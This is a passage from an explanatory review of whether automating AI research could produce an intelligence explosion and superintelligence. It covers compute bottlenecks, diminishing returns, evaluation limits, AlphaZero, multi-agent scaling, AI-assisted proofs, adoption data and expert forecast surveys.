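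- **From more research effort to more capable AI.** Some of the acceleration came from research becoming more productive, for instance through reinforcement learning. That makes this step look a little stronger than he had thought.

The middle step is the most open to dispute. According to Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic, described in the previous section, extra compute for experiments explains more than half of the acceleration. If he is right, the doubling is weaker evidence of what labour can achieve when compute is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation also suggests that feedback well below the threshold could eventually double the pace of algorithmic progress, so a doubling alone can't show that the threshold is near.

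A better test would compare successive generations of models. If each new index point added more to research effort than the last, with compute held constant, the feedback would be getting stronger. METR may have seen such evidence in the material that Anthropic removed.

Davidson concludes that whether progress would keep accelerating "still could go either way". Even if it does not, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, and he doubts that society could cope with that.

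## What could slow or stop that feedback

Besides researchers, AI research needs computers for experiments, discoveries still within reach, and tests that distinguish better systems from worse ones. A shortage of any of these could slow AI progress, keep it from accelerating, or limit how capable AI becomes. A limit on capability would matter most, because progress that never accelerates can still lead to superintelligence if it stays fast for long enough.

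### Compute for experiments

Someone with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. If AI supplies plenty of labour while compute stays fixed, the pace of research depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, in the production function

F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

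F is research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is labour and γ is the weight of compute. When σ is 1, the function becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the form of Greenblatt's formula for the speed of research. Labour and compute can largely replace each other when σ is above 1, but a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve when σ is below 1.

Suppose compute and labour have equal weights, compute stays at 1 and labour rises from 1 to 100. If σ is 0.5, research effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 2. If σ is 2, it rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)² ≈ 30.

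| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 100 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | 266 | No limit |

Automation could increase labour by even more than this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. A model used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the paper calculates that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's AI. But at an elasticity of 0.5, all those extra researchers would only double research effort.

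*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for progress to keep accelerating, which depend on σ. If σ is above 1, the return to research has to exceed 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, the return has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

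They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations, each for one company in one year. If a company can easily replace labour with compute, it should buy much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. On this basis they estimated an elasticity of 2.58.

The second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so it divides research compute by the compute used for training. The estimated elasticity then falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

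The two results conflict because the price of compute fell relative to wages, while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout. That suggests compute can replace labour if it was getting cheaper relative to wages, but that labour can't replace compute if it was getting more expensive.

The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, which makes the second estimate especially fragile. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

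More efficient algorithms would not remove the bottleneck in the second version, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for frontier training runs by the same proportion. Running smaller experiments might remove it. A researcher who can learn what works at the frontier from a model a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many experiments. Scaling laws already allow some extrapolation from small models to large ones, and automated researchers might get better at it. But some methods, such as the transformer, show their full advantage only at large scale.

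Training compute could be a limit too. In an extreme case described by Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals

min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms achieve nothing until the company gets more compute.

Neither limit has to be permanent. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two slower feedback loops, one in which AI designs better chips and a later one in which it helps build more of them. A compute bottleneck would prevent acceleration through software alone and make progress depend on the speed of chip factories. To find out whether such a bottleneck exists, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers would add little but doubling both would add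 a lot, compute is the bottleneck.

### The time each generation takes

An improved AI can't help with research until it is finished. Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can't head towards infinity at a fixed date unless the time between generations of AI rapidly shrinks towards zero.

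Training time limits the speed of an intelligence explosion but doesn't prevent growth from accelerating. If a company produced four generations of models in a year, and they multiplied efficiency by 2, 3, 4 and 5, the total gain would be 120-fold. Developers can also improve an existing model through further training without starting again. The limit would be visible if each generation brought larger gains while the interval between generations stayed the same.

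### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence of diminishing returns to research comes from a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that steady progress took more and more research in fields from agriculture to drug development. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

The philosopher David Thorstad used this evidence in 2024 to argue against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will rapidly become far more intelligent than people. That would require growth to accelerate through many rounds of improvement, and he sees little reason to expect this when each round is harder than the last. He also argues that exponential growth in computing may bring much slower growth in intelligence. For example, chess programs' ratings rose in nearly a straight line for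 over 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, is a strong assumption. In finite systems, frictions usually bend such growth into an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research.

Bloom's findings don't rule out an explosion, though. Over the four decades Bloom studied, chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times. The return to research was about 5 doublings of density per doubling of researchers, far above the threshold of 1, even though ideas were getting harder to find. Progress in chips didn't feed on itself because chips couldn't do the research. The comparison is imperfect because chip research also needed growing amounts of equipment, so the return to labour alone would be lower. But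 it shows that diminishing returns can be severe and still leave room for acceleration.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the point with the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. After full automation, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the last, and progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The average implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which is odd if researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. If the pace only doubled, with the same return to research, reaching that speed would take almost two years. Both figures assume there is no shortage of compute.

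According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found from more recent spending data that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress cost more than the last. Their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find.

Diminishing returns always make progress slower than it would otherwise be, but they prevent acceleration only if research gets harder faster than the automated workforce can compensate. Rising costs alone can't show that this has happened. The evidence would be clearer if the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency stayed flat or fell after AI had taken over the research, even though automated labour kept growing and compute was not the obstacle.

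### The easy gains run out

The growth models used so far count all progress as one quantity, so they treat a hundred small improvements as equivalent to one deep insight. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) separate improvements by difficulty. Agents are like robots that pick apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches, while people are slower but can reach the whole tree. The share of apples left on the tree is

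s·e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − s)·e^(−hH)

where s is the share that agents can reach, H and A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and h and a are how quickly each finds apples.

Suppose agents can reach half the apples and, for the same money, find those ten times as quickly as people (s = 0.5, a = 1, h = 0.1). One unit of spending on agents picks 32% of the apples, while the same spending on people picks 10%. After ten units, agents alone have picked 50% and can pick no more, while people alone have picked 63%. The most efficient plan is to spend about the first 2.2 units on agents and the rest on people.

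A second agent adds much less than a second person. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimated that agents in March 2026 could contribute the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work to an already optimised program, but that running them twice would not double that contribution.

Their evidence includes a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. One human invention, a new training algorithm called Muon, cut training time by 21%, and larger companies later adopted it. Two improvements made with AI saved about 1% each by using faster library code and combining two operations. In a separate experiment, the researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on his training program for two days. The agent tried about 700 changes, and the 20 or so that helped made training about 11% faster.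 Karpathy called the gains real but not groundbreaking.

The model also explains why agents get much better results elsewhere. Mythos Preview sped up a program 52-fold, but that program started with many easy improvements left to make. In the competition, people had already found most of them.

These examples are from March 2026 or earlier, and stronger models can find harder improvements. If each generation's gain in capability comes from the improvements the last one found, progress sustains itself when there are enough improvements just beyond what current agents can find. If a one-unit gain lets agents find improvements that add 1.2 units to the next generation's capability, the gains keep growing. If those improvements add only 0.8 units, the gains shrink and approach a total of five units, including the first.

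Cunningham and colleagues add that some parts of AI development have little room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs a model already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect code could only double the model's speed. If a system splits its compute equally between two necessary processes, eliminating the compute used by one only halves the total. AI progress might therefore come in spurts, each ending when the remaining compute goes to something that agents can't improve.

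*Lossy self-improvement* predicts that waste will cause a similar slowdown, because more agents and compute bring more repetition. It forecasts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect.

Each generation of agents can make progress only until it runs out of easy gains, and progress won't accelerate if the next generation can't get much further. Companies could test for this by giving each new model a program that its predecessor had already optimised as far as it could. If the gains shrank with each generation, that would suggest that the deep discoveries still depend on people.

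### Knowing which system is better

An automated researcher needs a way to tell which of its ideas worked. It can time a program or measure a model's loss, but neither shows whether the model has become more generally intelligent. Comparisons with experts also become less useful as models improve, because two models that beat the experts every time get the same score, even if one is far better.

Optimising for an imperfect test wastes part of the effort. Suppose researchers try many changes to a model and keep the one with the highest score. If half the variation in scores reflects general ability and half reflects quirks of the test, on average only half the apparent gain is real. If the scores also follow a bell curve, trying a million changes instead of a thousand would make the expected real gain only 1.5 times as large. Even a vast automated workforce therefore can't make up for a poor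 test just by trying more changes.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, thinks science in general has this problem. Individual researchers have become more productive while, by most measures, collective progress has slowed. He thinks this is partly because productivity is obvious at once but progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so researchers optimise for productivity instead. AI could make this worse if they all use similar models and get similar ideas.

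He also expects people to remain a bottleneck even when AI does every task that anyone can specify, because the work between those tasks is hard to formalise. He cites software as a precedent, since many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release products only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an essay quoted by Smith, replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. Both fields allow a model to practise thousands of times and check the results. This argument is persuasive for making training cheaper, because researchers can measure the saving, but less so for choosing what to train a model to do. METR found in its tests that current models still can't design useful evaluations.

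Researchers can keep improving the score on a poor test, so the bottleneck might be hard to notice. It could limit general ability to about the level that people can still judge, unless AI learns to build better tests or developers rely on slower evidence such as scientific discoveries. A warning sign would be a growing gap between scores on the tests that developers use and results on new tests or real work.

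### Narrow acceleration

For AI to speed up its own improvement, it only has to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that are useful elsewhere. If algorithms start improving twice as fast, but each gain in efficiency raises broad abilities only half as much, those abilities improve no faster than before.

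In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) questions the usual view that general superintelligence would soon follow the automation of AI research. He observes that AI companies once pursued general intelligence but now concentrate on programming and AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

Other fields may also provide worse feedback than AI research does. Chan and colleagues note that advances in biology, for example, may depend on slower, noisier or more expensive experiments.

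Narrow progress could still lead to broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that, while optimising for benchmarks, discovers how to learn from very little data and keep learning after its release. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that it is a mistake to think GPT-6 can already do all office work, and that current models' weak ability to learn makes them less productive. If automated researchers fixed this weakness, the same method could help in almost every occupation.

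Narrow acceleration therefore delays ASI but doesn't permanently prevent it. If faster progress in programming and mathematics also brings faster progress on tasks that developers haven't targeted, that would be evidence that the acceleration isn't narrow.

### Naam's case against an imminent explosion

The writer Ramez Naam combines several of these objections in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that progress needs exponentially growing resources and that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the current pace, and he sees no sign of runaway acceleration. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology. He also acknowledges that forecasters have often underestimated it and that better data could change his conclusion.

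Naam's estimate that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger is much more pessimistic than that of Cunningham and colleagues, whose central figures imply only about 1.8 times. Their calculation gives 5.3 times, near the bottom of Naam's range, if AI has doubled researchers' productivity instead of quadrupling it and algorithmic efficiency grows 2.1-fold a year instead of threefold. Both changes are plausible, but so are changes in the other direction, so Naam's range seems too confident as a central estimate.

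The argument that there was no sign of acceleration has also weakened since Naam wrote in September 2026. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) gives reasons for caution besides the redactions in METR's report. METR has close ties to the industry, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. These are good reasons to want independent data, but Anthropic's own public estimate was lower than METR's, which makes it less likely that METR was simply repeating the company's marketing.

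Naam's stronger evidence is the gap between benchmarks and real research. In his November follow-up, he found that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time inside the company had grown much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. Part of the gap could arise because researchers give better agents harder work. But if it keeps widening on a fixed set of real research tasks, that would suggest AI is improving faster at what developers can score than at research.

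## From human level to far beyond it

Some programs have become far better than the best people, and the clearest example did so without copying anyone. A model that only copied people would have no obvious way to become much better than they are.

### Learning from search

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from nothing but the rules. Its network takes a position and produces a probability p for each legal move and a value v between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). Training repeats this cycle:

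1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulations, each of which follows a line of play until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates.
2. The simulations favour moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, or that earlier simulations have neglected. Good moves therefore collect the most visits.
3. The program picks its move according to the share of visits, π, that each move received.
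4. When the game ends, the rules give the result z: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
5. Training moves p towards π and v towards z by lowering (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large weights.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search finds that the third move wins, and it visits the moves 150, 90 and 560 times. Training then pushes the probabilities towards 19%, 11% and 70%. The next search starts from a better guess, so another 800 simulations find still better moves.

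Search made AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor that played only Go, much stronger. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, and with search it had 5,185. With that gap, the stronger player should lose about one game in 200,000. Training turns some of that advantage into better first guesses by the network, and search then improves on those.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero only about 60,000. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute force fails in nearly every serious domain, chess included, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently.

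Language models can go through a similar cycle wherever a computer can check their answers, whether or not a person could have found them. In DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to programs and an automatic test selects the best ones. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method, from 1969.

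People also depend on feedback to become experts. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites a 1992 review of which professions develop real expertise. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants do, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts mostly don't, because they rarely get quick, clear feedback. In those latter professions, a machine might beat the professionals without being very good, so superhuman ability would mean less there than it does in chess.

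### Speed, memory and copying

A program no cleverer than a person could still outperform them because it runs on a computer. Genewein and colleagues list advantages that grow as computers improve. A model can take in several books in seconds, whereas someone reading 250 words a minute needs almost seven hours for a 100,000-word book. A model can also have a much larger working memory than a person, and with more computing power it can think faster or follow several lines of thought at once.

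The ability to copy a model may matter most. Training a second surgeon takes more than a decade, but a second copy of a trained model needs only another computer. The copy can include memories as well as skills, so if an agent has spent a week learning its way around a large program, its operator can make a hundred copies with the same knowledge of it. Identical copies can also pool what they learn. If a thousand copies each practise a different task, a training program can average the changes to their weights and give every copy the result. Current models pool their learning this way only during training.

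The computer scientist Neil Lawrence thinks slow communication may have helped people. They can exchange very little of what their brains process, so they have to compress the world into deep models and abstractions. A machine that can exchange raw data has less need for abstractions and might never form good ones. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human text seem to pick up human abstractions, at least to some degree.

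The number of copies a company can run depends on how much each one costs. If computing costs keep falling fourfold a year, a workload that costs $1 billion today will cost about $244,000 ($1 billion / 4⁶) after six years, so a company that kept spending $1 billion a year could run 4,096 such workloads. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that customers' prices for a given level of performance have fallen even faster, 5- to 13-fold a year, though competition between sellers explains part of that.

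These savings apply to abilities that AI already has. More capable systems may need much more computing power, and in cybersecurity an attacker or defender with an old model may lose to an opponent with a new one, however cheap the old model is.

Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to superintelligence. Whether they would depends on what the systems can do together.

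### What more agents add

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues had an open model attempt real software repairs. It fixed 15.9% of the problems when given one attempt at each, and 56% when given 250. Software tests identified the successful repairs. On problems without such a check, the answer was either the most common one or the one a reward model scored highest, and accuracy stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

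Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If each copy's estimate has an error variance of σ² and any two copies' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n estimates has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten copies reduces the variance by 45%, and averaging a million reduces it by only 50%. Averaging different models, or copies with different information, would reduce it more.

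Dividing up the work is more promising, but its value depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 180 configurations. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

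Some of the gain from teams of agents comes from using more computing. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a lead agent with several helpers did 90% better than a single agent on its internal research tasks. But such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and on a related benchmark, token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance.

Human organisations also gain from specialisation, because people who spend years on different subjects can do things together that none could do alone. Genewein and colleagues say specialisation among today's AI agents is often superficial, since the specialists may be one model with different instructions. They expect future groups of agents to need fewer layers of management than human organisations, because an AI manager could talk to every member directly. Specialists could also do the same work with less computing, and the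 group could use the computing saved to run more specialists.

Researchers don't yet know whether a group of near-identical models can achieve more together than its members' separate work combined. Experiments so far support using large groups for work that can be split into parts or checked reliably. They provide little evidence that a million average researchers would have the ideas of one exceptional researcher.

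### Mathematics that people had not reached

In the autumn of 2026, AI solved several problems that mathematicians and computer scientists had worked on for decades. In the three cases below, a computer checked the main result in the proof language Lean, but the amount of human direction varied.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero. It states that all of these points except a known, simple set have a real part of exactly ½. This tightly limits how far the number of primes up to x can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude, consisting of 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the standard statement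 of the hypothesis and that several independently written checkers had accepted it.

Alpöge had a large part in this. In a note quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he explains that he was combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the right full-scale version. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". At one point Claude suggested studying a sum of length X by applying a construction called a theta lift about √X times in a row, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* article that contrasts these months of expert guidance with the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

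The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the hypothesis was that the worst cases must take exponential time, meaning at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October. Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

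People contributed much less here. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. The website hosting the paper labels it as mostly AI-generated text, of which people understand "some parts". The result has no practical use so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's version tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

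In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing an "exotic" sphere. A continuous map can match this space point for point with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, but no such map is smooth in both directions. A map can be smooth in only one direction, as y = x³ is, because its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at zero. A proof that a sphere is exotic must show that every possible match fails to be smooth in at least one direction. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributes its six papers to an unnamed internal model, which leaves open how much its mathematicians steered the work. The Lean proof covers the existence of one exotic sphere, but not the papers' claim that there are infinitely many.

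Lean checks the formal proof, not any explanation that comes with it. The Lean proof of the exotic sphere takes a different route from OpenAI's lead paper, so mathematicians still have to check the paper's argument. Torres cites an analysis by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result didn't match the written proof either.

These discoveries show that AI can go beyond what its teachers knew, but they are weaker evidence that it can form fundamentally new concepts. The mathematician Terence Tao said in a March interview that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas (quoted in Kai Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Alpöge calls his proof a descendant of an older argument, and one number theorist said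 that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. That sounds more like new connections than a new type of mathematics, but mathematicians will need much longer to understand the proof.

Kai Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. The two views are compatible, because no program can check a wedding plan the way a proof checker checks a proof. Companies publicise their models' successes, so outsiders don't know how many famous problems the models have failed to solve.

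### Whether intelligence depends on its surroundings

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, who later created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued that no mind is intelligent in general. A human brain is specialised for human life, and most of what people can do comes from their civilisation's language, books and tools. People tens of thousands of years ago had similar brains but could do far less. If surroundings are the main limit on what people can do, a much better brain would add little without better surroundings. Chollet added that no individual has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own, and that civilisation as a whole improves itself without an intelligence explosion.

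Part of his case rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied in 2017 that the real world is far more orderly than the average possible world, so some methods can be better than others at nearly everything that matters in it. Intelligence also depends on the brain, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home does not learn physics.

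Chollet's objection is strongest against a single program that rewrites itself in isolation. AI systems now start with much of civilisation's written knowledge, and millions of agents sharing tools and results would be more like a civilisation than a brain. If civilisations can improve themselves in a way that single brains can't, such a population could do so faster than ours. But it would still need new data and instruments, which it couldn't get by thinking alone.

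### Hard problems and slow experiments

Some limits apply to any intelligence. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light, the energy that computation requires, and problems that no program can solve. They add that such limits rarely settle whether a particular feat, such as stopping ageing, is possible.

The search for the shortest route through a set of cities shows why. With 60 cities, there are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible round trips, more than any computer could try, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Yet in 2006 researchers exploited the structure of the problem to find the provably shortest route through 85,900 points. Conversely, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit, was refuted without making any practical calculation faster.

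Unpredictability is a more serious limit. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times as precisely extends a useful forecast by only about 20 days, because the errors grow a thousandfold in about ten doublings. Lawrence concludes that extra intelligence is of limited use beyond a certain horizon. Sotala accepts that there are limits but doubts that people are close to them. In a forecasting tournament on world events, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. But the tournament compared people only with one another, so it doesn't show how close the best forecasters are to the limit. In a separate study of long-term political forecasts, experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

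One definition of ASI requires a system to work at least ten times as fast as a whole research field. Slow physical experiments may also make that speed impossible in parts of medicine and biology. For example, a trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years. A system could still be far better than people at choosing and interpreting experiments in these areas.

### Capability, power and adoption

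In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People are powerful mainly because of their technology, and an AI system gains power only as people connect it to money, machines and decisions. That takes time, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign both the buildings and the work to suit it. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, because much of the remaining error is unavoidable.

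They updated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). The three researchers call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they still think the speed of its effects will be determined by how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be clearly checked and its performance on open-ended ones.

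Figures on adoption mostly fit this view:

- A quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Fortune in December 2026.
- In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day.
- McKinsey's 2026 survey found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit had stayed at 37%.
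- US output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts at the low end of its range over the past two years.

Even in software, where AI is strongest, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that it raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

These figures are better evidence about current AI than about superintelligence. Companies have to reorganise around today's models partly because the models can't learn a job or check their own work reliably. A company would need to reorganise less for a system that could do both, as it would for a capable new employee. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that AI agents might form fully automated corporations. These would not have to wait for existing companies to change, but they would still need customers, premises and legal permission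 to operate.

Slow adoption may also do little to delay AI research, because only a few companies do most of it and they adopt their own tools very quickly. AI could therefore become far more capable while hospitals and courts change little. Superintelligence is a level of ability, so the argument about institutions is more about what would happen after it arrived than whether it can arrive. But if most businesses gain little from AI, they will pay less for it, and AI companies will have less money for new hardware.

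In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) shares much of this scepticism but thinks it supports a narrower conclusion than sceptics often draw. He writes that the best sceptical arguments suggest at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and social change more gradual than its proponents expect. They are not arguments against the predicted direction of change. He also knows of no decisive argument against the faster scenario, so he thinks sceptics should take seriously the possibility that they are wrong.

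Distinguishing direction from scale is useful for judging how society should prepare, but it isn't enough to determine whether AI will become superintelligent, because the definition of ASI sets a minimum scale. AI could keep pulling ahead of people in mathematics and software while remaining no better than a good professional at running a company or choosing a research programme. Its proponents would then be right about the direction, but AI would not be superintelligent.

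## What forecasters and researchers expect

Published forecasts of advanced AI range from 2027 to the twenty-second century, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are forecasting different events. AGI, automated AI research and superintelligence could arrive years apart. Even "automated research" has two meanings, since AI might be able to do the research well before companies stop employing people to do it. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable once AI could make the same improvements as human researchers at the same cost.

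### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 edition of a survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace also led the earlier editions, which had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is far more demanding than AGI, because a typical person is bad at most skilled jobs, but less demanding than ASI, which requires AI to outperform large groups of experts.

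In 2016, the combined answers gave a 50% chance of reaching this point by 2061, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). In 2022 the date was 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that by October 2023 it had moved to 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved even further, from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

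Some respondents got a question about jobs instead of tasks. They estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their dates were much later:

| Milestone | 50% chance, 2022 survey | 50% chance, 2023 survey | 10% chance, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do every task | 2060 | 2047 | 2027 |
| AI can do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 | 2037 |

If machines could do every task, they could do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Yet the 2023 answers put tasks at 2047 and occupations at 2116, 69 years later. The word "occupation" may have made people think of judges, priests or nannies, whom many would not want to replace, although the question was only whether suitable machines could be built. The wording mattered much less for the earliest plausible dates, since the 10% years are only ten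 years apart. Quoting only 2047 or only 2116 can therefore give a misleading impression of how soon researchers expect rapid change.

The dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three points, such as 10% by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2090. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's points and then combine the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

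### A panel with questions that people can check

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions its members repeatedly over three years. Most of its questions have answers that anyone can check later. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives the example of when self-driving cars will account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers given in August and September 2025 by 277 experts, 58 superforecasters (people with very good records at predicting world events) and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks.

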